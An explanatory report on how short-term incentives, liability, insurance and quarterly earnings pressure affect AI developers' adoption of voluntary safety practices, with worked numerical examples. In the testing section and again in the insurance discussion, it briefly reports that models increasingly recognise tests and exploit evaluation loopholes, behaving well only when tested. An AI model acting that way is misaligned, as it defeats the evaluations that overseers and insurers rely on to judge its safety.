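# How short-term incentives affect whether AI developers adopt voluntary safety practices

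## Voluntary safety practices and the companies that decide on them

AI developers, the companies that train the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, decide for themselves on many of the measures that could keep those models from doing harm. A voluntary safety practice is a measure to reduce harm that a company adopts without being legally required to. Such practices require money and time now, while their benefits come later, are uncertain, and go partly to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. This raises the question of whether pressure for quick results leads developers to adopt fewer safety practices than they otherwise would.

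Suppose a company has just finished training a model and expects a rival to launch a comparable one within the month. Its safety team has noticed that the model gives better answers about growing pathogens than its predecessor. The team cannot yet tell how much this would help a beginner, so it asks for six more weeks of testing. During that time the company earns nothing from the new model, and some customers may sign with the rival. If the team finds nothing, the company has little to show for the delay, and if the team finds and repairs a fault, nobody outside the company learns of the harm it prevented. Companies have faced similar uncertainty in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices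 develop biological weapons.

### The practices and their costs

The main burden of testing before release is the time it takes. Staff try to get the model to give dangerous help, measure what it can do in fields such as hacking and biology, and repeat the tests after each fix. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes testing harder and means a clean result from a quick test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

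Outside evaluators need access to the model, computing power and help from the company's engineers, and wider access brings some risk of leaks. The company also gives up some freedom, because the evaluators may reach an unwelcome conclusion a week before launch and, if the contract allows, publish it.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of these documents against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. By their standard, a framework should require a safeguard of a set strength if a measured capability passes a set level, and a pause in development or release if the company cannot get the safeguard to work. Such commitments are easy to write,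 but keeping them can mean giving up a launch. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which leave them room not to follow through.

Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, requires spending on security staff and hardware. It also slows down researchers who would like easy access to the files. But anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is the company's main commercial asset, so the company has a strong reason of its own to pay for protection.

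Reporting an incident to regulators or the public costs a developer little money, but it can damage the developer's reputation and invite lawsuits, and much of the benefit goes to other developers, who can avoid the same failure. Safety research is somewhat similar, because publishing the results makes them available to competitors. It also uses staff and computing power that could go into the next product.

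The last type of safety practice is investment in governance, such as directors without a financial stake, a risk officer with the power to stop a launch, or internal auditors who report to the board. Founders and investors who adopt these measures give up some control, because someone else may overrule them. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described anything like an executive risk officer in detail, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. However, they scored the companies' written frameworks, so a company that scored zero may still have internal auditors its framework doesn't mention.

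### What the law now requires

Several of these practices are no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The legislature largely copied what companies already did. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it acknowledged that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but objected that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. A large developer must now write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, weight security and the company's internal use of its own models. It must also publish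 summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model.

Under the act, a company has to describe how it approaches each subject but may set its own thresholds. It may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the act counts as large. A fine of this size gives a company little reason to accept a six-week delay, and penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives their lawyers some reason to keep the promises vague. Stelling and colleagues also pointed out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

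New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened the portal where large developers must register. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the law uses the same size thresholds as California's, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours where California allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting on 1 January 2028 according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. California has passed laws on who may carry out AI audits, but they do not require any developer to commission one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

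Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) reported on the debate on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

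Signing the European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has obliged providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these providers on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million. Companies that do not sign the code must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

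The code's safety chapter addresses the six-week decision more directly than any of the American laws. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. They must identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and if not, add safeguards and repeat the process. Signatories still write their own criteria for what is acceptable. They must also have confirmed their framework at least two weeks before the release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. Enforcement has only begun. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists safety, security and external evaluation among their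 subjects.

In December 2026 the line between required and voluntary runs roughly as follows.

| Practice | Required by law, or by the EU code for signatories | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | California: publish a summary of risk assessments by the release. EU: assess and reduce large-scale risks | How long to test; which results stop a launch |
| Outside evaluation | California: disclose how far outsiders took part. EU code: external evaluators, with exemptions. Illinois: yearly audits from 2028 | In the US, whether to commission any before 2028 |
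| Frontier safety framework | California and EU code: have one and follow it | Thresholds and safeguards |
| Security of weights | California: describe the measures. EU: adequate protection | In the US, the level of protection |
| Incident reporting | California: 15 days. EU code: 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Failures below the legal definitions |
| Safety research | No general duty | Budget, topics, publication |
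| Independent oversight inside the company | California: describe internal governance | Who sits on the board; who can stop a launch |

Companies also adopt practices because they see a law coming. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The framework was legally voluntary, but it is weak evidence of what a developer does without legal pressure.

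### Listed and private developers

The companies that decide on voluntary safety practices raise money in different ways. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Meta develops its models in-house; Alphabet and Meta have both been publicly traded for years. Elon Musk's xAI belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put its market value at about $1.76 trillion after the first day and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. OpenAI remains private. In September it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are* (Raj, 2026).

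| Developer | Financing | Accounts it must publish | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unit of a listed company (Alphabet) | Quarterly, within Alphabet's | Google signed |
| Meta | Listed | Quarterly | Not signed |
| xAI | Part of a listed company (SpaceX, since June 2026) | Quarterly, within SpaceX's | Safety chapter only |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Quarterly, from now on | Signed |
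| OpenAI | Private | None | Signed |

The last column, which follows the list of signatories on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), does not correspond to the second column. Google and Meta have both been publicly traded for many years, but Google signed the code and Meta did not. A stock market listing therefore does not by itself determine a company's safety decisions. It also matters who holds the votes, which special share classes and trusts complicate at several of these companies.

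A company listed in the United States files an audited annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, and a shorter report after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. A proposal would allow half-yearly reports instead. The company must also disclose certain major events, usually within four business days, and describe the main risks to its business. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares. None of these filings has a standard line for spending on safety tests. If a company delays a launch from March to May, investors see lower first-quarter revenue, but the accounts don't show any accident that the delay prevented.

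In late September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this kind of pressure as a reason to stay private for now. Raj reported that Altman did not want additional pressure while the company worked out what it would take to make safety claims about much more capable models, but that he also said waiting too long to list would be bad for the world. His remark is evidence that someone who makes these decisions expects a listing to add pressure. It is weak evidence that private ownership removes the pressure, because Altman had an interest in presenting the postponed listing favorably, and a company raising $30 billion has investors to satisfy whether or not it is listed.

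### Short-termism and ordinary profit-seeking

Short-termism means giving near-term results more weight than the company's own long-run value justifies. People often use the word for any decision that puts money before safety, which confuses two different problems.

Suppose, for illustration, that the six-week delay costs the company $300 million, and that the extra testing would on average prevent later losses worth $500 million in today's money from lawsuits, lost customers and a withdrawn product. An owner who cared only about profit would wait. If the managers launch anyway because the $300 million would hurt the quarter's results or the next funding round, they are being short-termist and harming their own shareholders.

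Now suppose that the testing would save the company only $200 million in losses, and people outside it $2 billion. Launching on time is then the profitable choice, even for an owner who plans to keep the shares for thirty years. The $2 billion is an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the company and so does not enter its accounts. Longer horizons for managers and investors would correct the first decision but not this one. To change this one, liability or regulation, for instance, would have to make the company bear more of the harm, or its leaders would have to be willing to give up profit.

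A rushed launch does not prove short-termism, because models go out of date within months and, if early customers tend to stay, a patient owner may want speed as much as an impatient one. To prove it, researchers have to show that a company acted against its own long-run interest, for example by meeting a profit forecast through cuts to spending that would have paid for itself. This is especially hard with AI developers because nobody has good figures for the losses that a given test would prevent. A manager who wants to launch this quarter can sincerely estimate those losses at $200 million when a colleague would have said $500 million.

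## How the timing of costs and benefits decides whether a practice is adopted

The manager who puts the prevented losses at $200 million and the colleague who puts them at $500 million are both comparing a cost now with a loss that may come years later. An inequality, the adoption condition, separates the quantities that enter this comparison. A company that cares only about its own finances gains by adopting a safety practice when

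c + d ≤ b + β^T · p · s · L

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Direct cost, such as staff and computing power | $200 million together with d |
| d | Revenue lost because the practice delays a product | (included above) |
| b | Near-term gain from the practice, such as extra customers | $20 million |
| β | Discount factor: what a dollar in one year is worth to the company today | 0.95 or 0.75 |
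| T | Years until the harm would occur | 5 |
| p | Cut in the probability of the harm | 0.02 |
| L | Total loss if the harm occurs | $50 billion |
| s | Share of that loss the company bears | 0.5 or 0.1 |

The numbers are only an illustration.

### Impatience, externality and competition

If the company bears half of the loss, the extra testing saves it 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $500 million on average, before discounting. A patient company with β = 0.95 values a dollar five years away at 0.95⁵, or 77 cents, so the saving is worth $387 million today. Adding the near-term gain of $20 million brings the total benefit to about $407 million. This exceeds the $200 million cost, so the company adopts the practice. An impatient company with β = 0.75 values the same dollar at only 24 cents, so it rejects the practice.

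| Company | Cost | Right side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (β = 0.95), bears half the loss | $200m | $407m | Adopts |
| Impatient (β = 0.75), bears half | $200m | $139m | Rejects |
| Does not discount at all (β = 1), bears a tenth | $200m | $120m | Rejects |
| Patient, bears half, delay costs $250m more | $450m | $407m | Rejects |
| Impatient, bears a tenth | $200m | $44m | Rejects |

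A developer rejects the practice when β falls below about 0.82. A young company that may not exist in five years has some reason to discount the future heavily, so a low β isn't always a sign of short-termism. But quarterly earnings targets or pay in shares can lead managers to discount the future more than the risk of failure justifies.

Impatience also matters much more when the harm is distant. If the disaster would come after one year instead of five, even the impatient company would value the testing at $395 million and adopt it. We should therefore expect short-term pressure to discourage practices that guard against slow or rare harms more than those that guard against faults customers would notice within weeks.

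The company that bears a tenth of the loss is patient, but it rejects the testing because the other nine-tenths is an externality. For society as a whole, the testing prevents an average loss of $1 billion, five times what it costs. In the fourth case, the company is patient and bears half the loss, but competition has made delay more expensive.

Removing one cause may not be enough when several are present. For the impatient company that bears a tenth of the loss, the right side is $44 million. It would rise to $97 million if the owners made the company patient, or to $139 million if a court instead made it bear half the loss. The company would still reject the testing in either case. Only both changes together would raise the right side to $407 million.

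A company might also reject the testing because it underestimates p. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as zero and that founders of young companies are often overconfident. If a company's leaders believe p is zero, greater patience or heavier liability won't change their decision, because both only multiply p.

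### Why a company bears only part of the harm

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. A company with $10 billion to lose can therefore bear at most a fifth of a $50 billion loss. With s at 0.2, even the patient company in the example would reject the testing, because the right side would be only $175 million. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people: once the damages are enough to bankrupt the developer, the developer has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

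Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental law, including work by Judson Boomhower (2019) on drilling, which also indicates that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But when a company fails, its owners lose future profits as well as present assets. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the prospect of losing those profits makes a company more careful if an accident is the most likely cause of failure, and less careful if low profits are. Trout thinks most AI startups are in the second position, since falling behind competitors threatens them more immediately than a rare disaster does.

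It is less clear that the largest developers are judgment-proof. Trout concluded in 2025 that Alphabet and Meta could easily survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thought insurers could cover for one company, but that several startups, possibly including OpenAI and Anthropic, could not. But the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, although it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. For a company with that much money, bankruptcy would limit the damages it pays only in a very large disaster.

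For such developers, it matters more whether anyone could make them pay for the harm. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that if a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. When many AI systems from different companies interact, it may be impossible to show whose system caused the damage. Governments can also reduce the share of the harm that a developer pays for, by funding emergency work and relief after a disaster without recovering the money from the company responsible.

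### Liability law

Liability law raises s by moving losses from victims to the developer. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. According to Trout, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. If every developer tests for two weeks, a victim will struggle to show that two weeks was careless. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Noema argues for treating frontier AI this way, as the law treats keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

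Recent legislation has mostly moved away from liability. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have put more weight on liability, and signed the transparency law SB 53 a year later. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Developers can still face ordinary lawsuits, and Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens of billions of dollars or more, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, though these insurers benefit if developers worry about being sued.

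The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argued in an abstract on LexBlog that strict liability would duplicate insurance that many victims already have. A developer's liability insurance would pay for injuries that the victims' own health or other policies also cover, and customers would pay for the duplication through higher prices. They would be worse off unless strict liability made them enough safer to justify the extra expense.

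Liability also does little to encourage safety research. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability should be central to AI governance, but acknowledges that it is poorly suited to promoting public goods, such as research results that competitors can use for free.

A bankrupt company cannot pay more compensation than it has. Noema proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. After a smaller accident that the developer can afford to pay for, a court could use these damages to charge the developer for having risked a much larger one.

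### Could insurers set safety standards?

Insurance is appealing because it turns a possible loss in five years into a bill this year. Suppose the company in the example must insure $20 billion of the $25 billion it stands to lose, and pays premiums at the start of each of the five years. If the insurer can see the extra testing and prices it fairly, the testing lowers the expected payout by 0.02 × $20 billion = $400 million, which takes $80 million off each year's premium. The impatient company values these savings at about $244 million today, which is enough for it to adopt the testing.

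But if the insurer can't tell whether the company ran the tests, the premium is the same either way, and the company bears only $5 billion of the loss. For the patient company, the right side falls from $407 million to $97 million, so the company drops testing it would have done without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. Whether insurance makes AI safer therefore depends heavily on what insurers can observe.

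Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, makes the case for optimism. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, so he has an interest in the conclusion. Insurers do not have to win the race between developers, and regulators require them to hold capital against rare disasters. They have also improved safety in other industries. American employers' injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable and insurers sent in inspectors. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which proved far more accurate than a government estimate of once in 20,000 years.

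These examples don't show how much of the improvement was due to insurers, because technology and regulation were changing at the same time. The reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania already had liability insurance when the 1979 nuclear accident happened there. American plant owners waited until after the accident to set up an industry body to inspect one another's plants and a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which now uses the inspections to set premiums. The pollution studies that Trout reviewed are more encouraging for AI disasters, because insurance seemed to reduce large accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, though it sometimes made companies more careless about small, frequent releases.

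Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers will do little to reduce AI risk, just as cyber insurers had little effect on their customers' overall risk. Companies kept most cyberattacks secret, so insurers had poor data. Insurers judged security through questionnaires that missed important technical details, and mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry. A customer that spent more on security often got no discount. Attackers also kept changing their methods, and an unexpected wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes kept investigators' findings off the record so that nobody could use them in court.

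Trout replies that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). He adds that even a crude premium based on size discourages companies from deploying too much risky technology. That is a fair point about deployment, but such a premium doesn't reward a company for testing its model longer. Trout also says that insurers can stress-test AI systems cheaply, which they could never do with a reactor. This argument is weaker now that models have begun to recognise tests, a problem that Bengio and colleagues described. An insurer that relies on such tests could give a discount to the developer of a model that behaves well only when tested.

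The more immediate problem is that very little insurance is available. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for AI errors, a thousandth of the loss in the example. The head of the AI insurer Testudo said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Its insurance did not fully pay for even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

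Insurers are cautious partly because one faulty model could harm thousands of their customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions of generative AI from general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

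Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. A developer could not use an insurer it owns by itself, as Google and Microsoft do for other risks, but the developers could form a mutual insurer together. If they refused, the government could make insurers offer the coverage jointly.

The price of such a policy would not change the decision in the example. Cutting the risk by two percentage points on a $2 billion policy saves the insurer $40 million on average, but the company needs at least $180 million beyond its near-term gain to justify the testing. The insurer would have more influence through the conditions it sets. If a developer could not legally operate without cover, an insurer could refuse it until the developer had done the tests. The insurer would then act much like a regulator and would need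 to know which tests are worth requiring. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that anyone knows this yet. Insurers seem better placed to spread a practice that already has a good record, like multi-factor authentication, than to work out how to catch a dangerous model.

Insurance also can't replace liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), which comments on a draft report for California, argued that insurance alone would probably not make AI companies bear the costs they impose. A developer has little reason to insure against a loss that no court would make it pay for.

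### Near-term gains from safety

Some safety practices pay for themselves quickly, so a company may adopt them even if it isn't thinking about disasters. For example, banks hesitate to use an AI system in their core business if it often invents facts, so a developer would win customers by making its system more reliable. A test for whether a model helps people make pathogens gives developers less commercial reason to act, because the people it protects are mostly not the ones buying the model.

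A business customer may still treat careful testing as a sign that a supplier is generally trustworthy. Trout argues that startups have begun to offer insurance and certificates for new AI products because companies struggle to judge the products' risks. Hindustan Times reported that insurers also sell policies to the major developers as a way to reassure regulators and investors. Even a small policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to take on some of it.

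Safety may also help with recruitment, since some researchers prefer to work for a developer they consider responsible. Much of an AI startup's value lies in its staff, and California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor, so staff have bargaining power. But they don't necessarily use it to push for safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned.

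Safety practices can also benefit developers by helping them avoid regulation. After Three Mile Island, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, not only the plant's owner. A serious AI accident could turn them against all AI developers. But a developer with a fifth of the market gets only about a fifth of the benefit of preventing a backlash, whether its own care or a competitor's prevents it. Each developer therefore has some reason to leave the expense to the others.

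The size of these gains is hard to estimate. Trout's argument about trust rests on the growth of a new insurance market, and he does not measure how many sales a developer gains from an additional safety practice. Revenue is a poor substitute for that measurement because it appears to depend on much besides safety. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, and its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion, but thezvi called this disappointing by the company's standards and blamed the relative quality of its models. A useful study would follow similar customers of two developers before and after only one of the developers published an outside evaluation.

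Investors may not value expensive safety measures much. The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down how much the company was willing to pay for safety and was written to make it sound like a normal business. If this interpretation is right, Anthropic may not have expected investors to reward such spending, since a company that did would have had good reason to emphasise it.

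## Quarterly reporting and pressure to meet earnings targets

Every three months, investors compare a listed company's profit with its earnings target, the profit that analysts or the company had forecast. Even a small miss can hurt the share price. eBay's shares fell 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent a share below forecasts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Managers who expect to miss the target can raise profit by delaying spending, including on safety. It is less clear why this would help the share price, since investors know that managers do it.

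### Stein's model of cuts that investors cannot see

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), the economist Jeremy Stein showed that managers may keep harming their company to support its share price even if they never fool anyone. In his model, part of a company's profit reflects its lasting strength and part is luck. Nobody can observe them separately, so investors use this year's profit to forecast later years. Managers can raise this year's profit by skipping useful spending, which lowers next year's profit by more. Investors see the profit but not the skipped spending.

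The managers also care about today's share price. They may plan to sell some of their shares, or their pay may depend on the price. A takeover could force them to sell, or the company may soon need to issue new shares.

Suppose the unseen spending is safety work. A developer can run five sets of tests each year. Each set costs $10 million and prevents faults that would cost the company money a year later. At a discount rate of 8%, a set is worth running if it prevents a loss of more than $10.8 million.

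| Tests | Loss prevented next year | Owner who cares about long-run value | Managers in Stein's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $18m | Runs | Run |
| B | $16m | Runs | Run |
| C | $14m | Runs | Skip |
| D | $12m | Runs | Skip |
| E | $10.5m | Skips | Skip |

The managers keep skipping tests until the last dollar they save costs the company this much next year:

(1 + r) / (1 − w) × (1 + w · a / r)

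Here r is the discount rate, 0.08, and w is the share of their stock that the managers sell at today's price, say 0.1. For each extra dollar of profit this year, investors raise their forecast for every later year by an amount a, say 20 cents. With these numbers the formula gives 1.2 × 1.25 = $1.50, so the managers skip any set of tests that prevents less than $15 million of harm. If they sold nothing, w would be zero and the formula would give $1.08, the same as for the owner. The managers therefore demand a 50% return from safety work where the owner would accept 8%. For a harm one year away, this has the same effect as lowering β in the adoption condition from 0.93 to 0.67.

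Each year the managers save $20 million by skipping tests C and D, and the company loses $26 million from faults that last year's skipped tests would have caught. The company is therefore $6 million a year poorer, reporting $494 million instead of the $500 million it would have earned by always running the tests. Investors work this out, add back the $6 million and value the company correctly.

If the managers ran all four worthwhile sets this year, profit would fall to $474 million, because the company would still have to pay for last year's faults. Investors would not know about the extra tests, so they would add back the usual $6 million and conclude that the underlying profit was only $480 million. They would then cut their forecast for every later year by $4 million, which would reduce the company's value by $50 million. Later results would correct the mistake, but too late for anyone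 who had already sold shares. Stein compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other does, and both end up worse off.

If a developer misses an earnings target because it delayed a launch for safety testing, telling investors so may not help much, because a company with weak sales could give the same explanation. Investors would find it easier to believe if an outside evaluator confirmed the reason for the delay.

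### Which developers the model fits

Stein's model applies only to spending that investors can't see, so he expected managers to avoid cutting spending on factories and equipment, which appears clearly in the accounts. Anyone can read a developer's frontier safety framework, but outsiders can rarely tell whether its staff spent two weeks or eight trying to get dangerous answers out of a model. If Stein's model holds for AI developers, investor pressure would reduce the testing behind a framework before it led a company to withdraw the framework itself.

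The pressure also depends on how much investors learn from current profit. Stein thought that young biotechnology companies would feel little of it, because their value depends on products that do not exist yet. Similarly, Anthropic's and OpenAI's profits this quarter are a poor guide to their profits in ten years. Investors probably base their forecasts for an AI developer on revenue growth and on how its newest model compares with its rivals' models instead. A six-week delay hurts both, so the same reasoning may apply with revenue in place of profit.

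In the model, belonging to a larger company, as Google DeepMind and xAI do, could either ease or worsen the short-term pressure on a developer. A parent with plenty of cash can fund research without issuing shares, which lowers w. But Stein warned that combining a research business with a mature one could make matters worse, because managers may take money from research to support the profits that investors expect from the mature business. A private company that must soon sell new shares, as OpenAI planned to, also has reason to look strong when it sells them.

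### Evidence on investment in general

Many executives say they would behave as Stein described. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal surveyed 400 executives for a paper published in 2005, and 78% said they would give up at least a small amount of long-term value to keep earnings smooth, according to *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposal to make quarterly reports optional. The survey recorded what executives said they would do rather than what they did, and "a small amount" could mean very little.

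*Real Effects of Frequent Financial Reporting* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2014 working paper, final version 2018) studies American companies that moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970, some voluntarily and others because the SEC required it. It matches each of 976 cases in which a company began to report more often with a company of similar size, industry and growth prospects that made no change. Relative to the matched companies, those that reported more often cut their yearly investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, by 1.7% of total assets, or 22% of the average level of investment. The reduction lasted at least five years.

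Results from Kraft and colleagues suggest that the fall in investment reflected short-termism. A fall is not necessarily bad, because closer scrutiny may stop managers from wasting money. But if that were the reason, the cuts should have come mainly from companies with cash to spare, and performance should have improved afterwards. Companies with the least spare cash also made cuts, and the study found no improvement in performance or efficiency, and some signs of a decline.

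They fit Stein's model less well, since spending on factories is visible and he expected managers to protect visible spending. A later model by Frank Gigler and colleagues fits better. In it, frequent reports lead impatient investors to judge a project before it has had time to pay off.

The British experience was different. Companies there had to publish quarterly statements from 2007 until the regulator dropped the rule in November 2014. In *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019) compared companies that began publishing these statements because of the rule with companies that had already done so voluntarily. They found virtually no effect on investment, whether measured as capital spending, research or intangible assets. The result held when they excluded the financial crisis years, 2008 to 2010.

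However, the British rule was much milder than the American one. It let companies describe their quarter in words, and the share that published both sales and profit figures fell from 16% in 2005 to 8% in 2010. Many therefore had no quarterly profit figure to protect. Earnings targets still became more common, as the share of companies that issued their own forecasts of yearly sales or profit rose from 28% to 50% over the same period.

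There is less evidence on what happens when companies report less often. Kraft and colleagues found only 71 lasting reductions in reporting frequency in their American data. They saw no clear change in investment afterward, but a sample that small could miss a real effect. In Britain, only 45 companies, 9% of the sample, had stopped quarterly reporting by October 2016. Quarterly reports may well have reduced investment in the United States when they were new, but neither study shows that abolishing them reverses the effect.

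### Injuries and pollution at companies that just meet their targets

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that workplace injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts, after accounting for other differences. The paper matched injury records for individual American workplaces from 2002 to 2011 with the financial results of the companies that owned them. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from 868 companies, according to the blog Metroforensics (2017). Before adjusting for other differences, about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed or comfortably beat them, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*.

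Companies that beat their forecasts by a wide margin did not have more injuries, which suggests that the increase was not simply a result of good business. The extra injuries went together with heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not observe a manager cancelling a safety course to reach a target, but the pattern is what one would expect if some managers did.

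The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more, and among companies that did a lot of business with the government, which can turn away bidders with poor safety records. In terms of the adoption condition, higher premiums and lost contracts make the company bear more of the harm, and sooner.

Pollution also tends to rise when companies are under pressure to meet earnings targets. Among 559 American companies between 1994 and 2018, releases of toxic chemicals were about 15% higher in years when a company met its profit forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. Plants can save money by temporarily switching off some of the equipment that cleans exhaust gases. But emissions of lead and ozone, which regulators monitor in real time, did not rise. Liu, Shen and colleagues found in *Gone with the wind* that factories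 in China emitted more sulphur dioxide between 2003 and 2012 when their owners were under earnings pressure, especially where monitoring and enforcement were weak.

The American companies with better environmental ratings polluted less overall, but their emissions rose more than other companies' in years when they only just met their earnings forecasts. A good record may let a company pollute more without being penalized. If AI developers behave similarly, a developer's reputation for safety would be least reliable in quarters when the company is close to missing an earnings target.

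A company's response to earnings pressure is short-termism only if it harms the company itself, not just other people. *Short-Termist Carbon Emissions* (Maeckle, 2024) found that carbon emissions grew between 4.3 and 4.99 percentage points faster at companies that just met their profit targets than at those that just missed them. Maeckle cautioned that this gap alone does not establish cause, because the two groups' managers may differ in skill. He therefore built a mathematical model of how boards and managers behave and fitted it to the data. In the model, removing managers' short-term incentives lowers emissions by 2.19% but also lowers profits by 0.43%.

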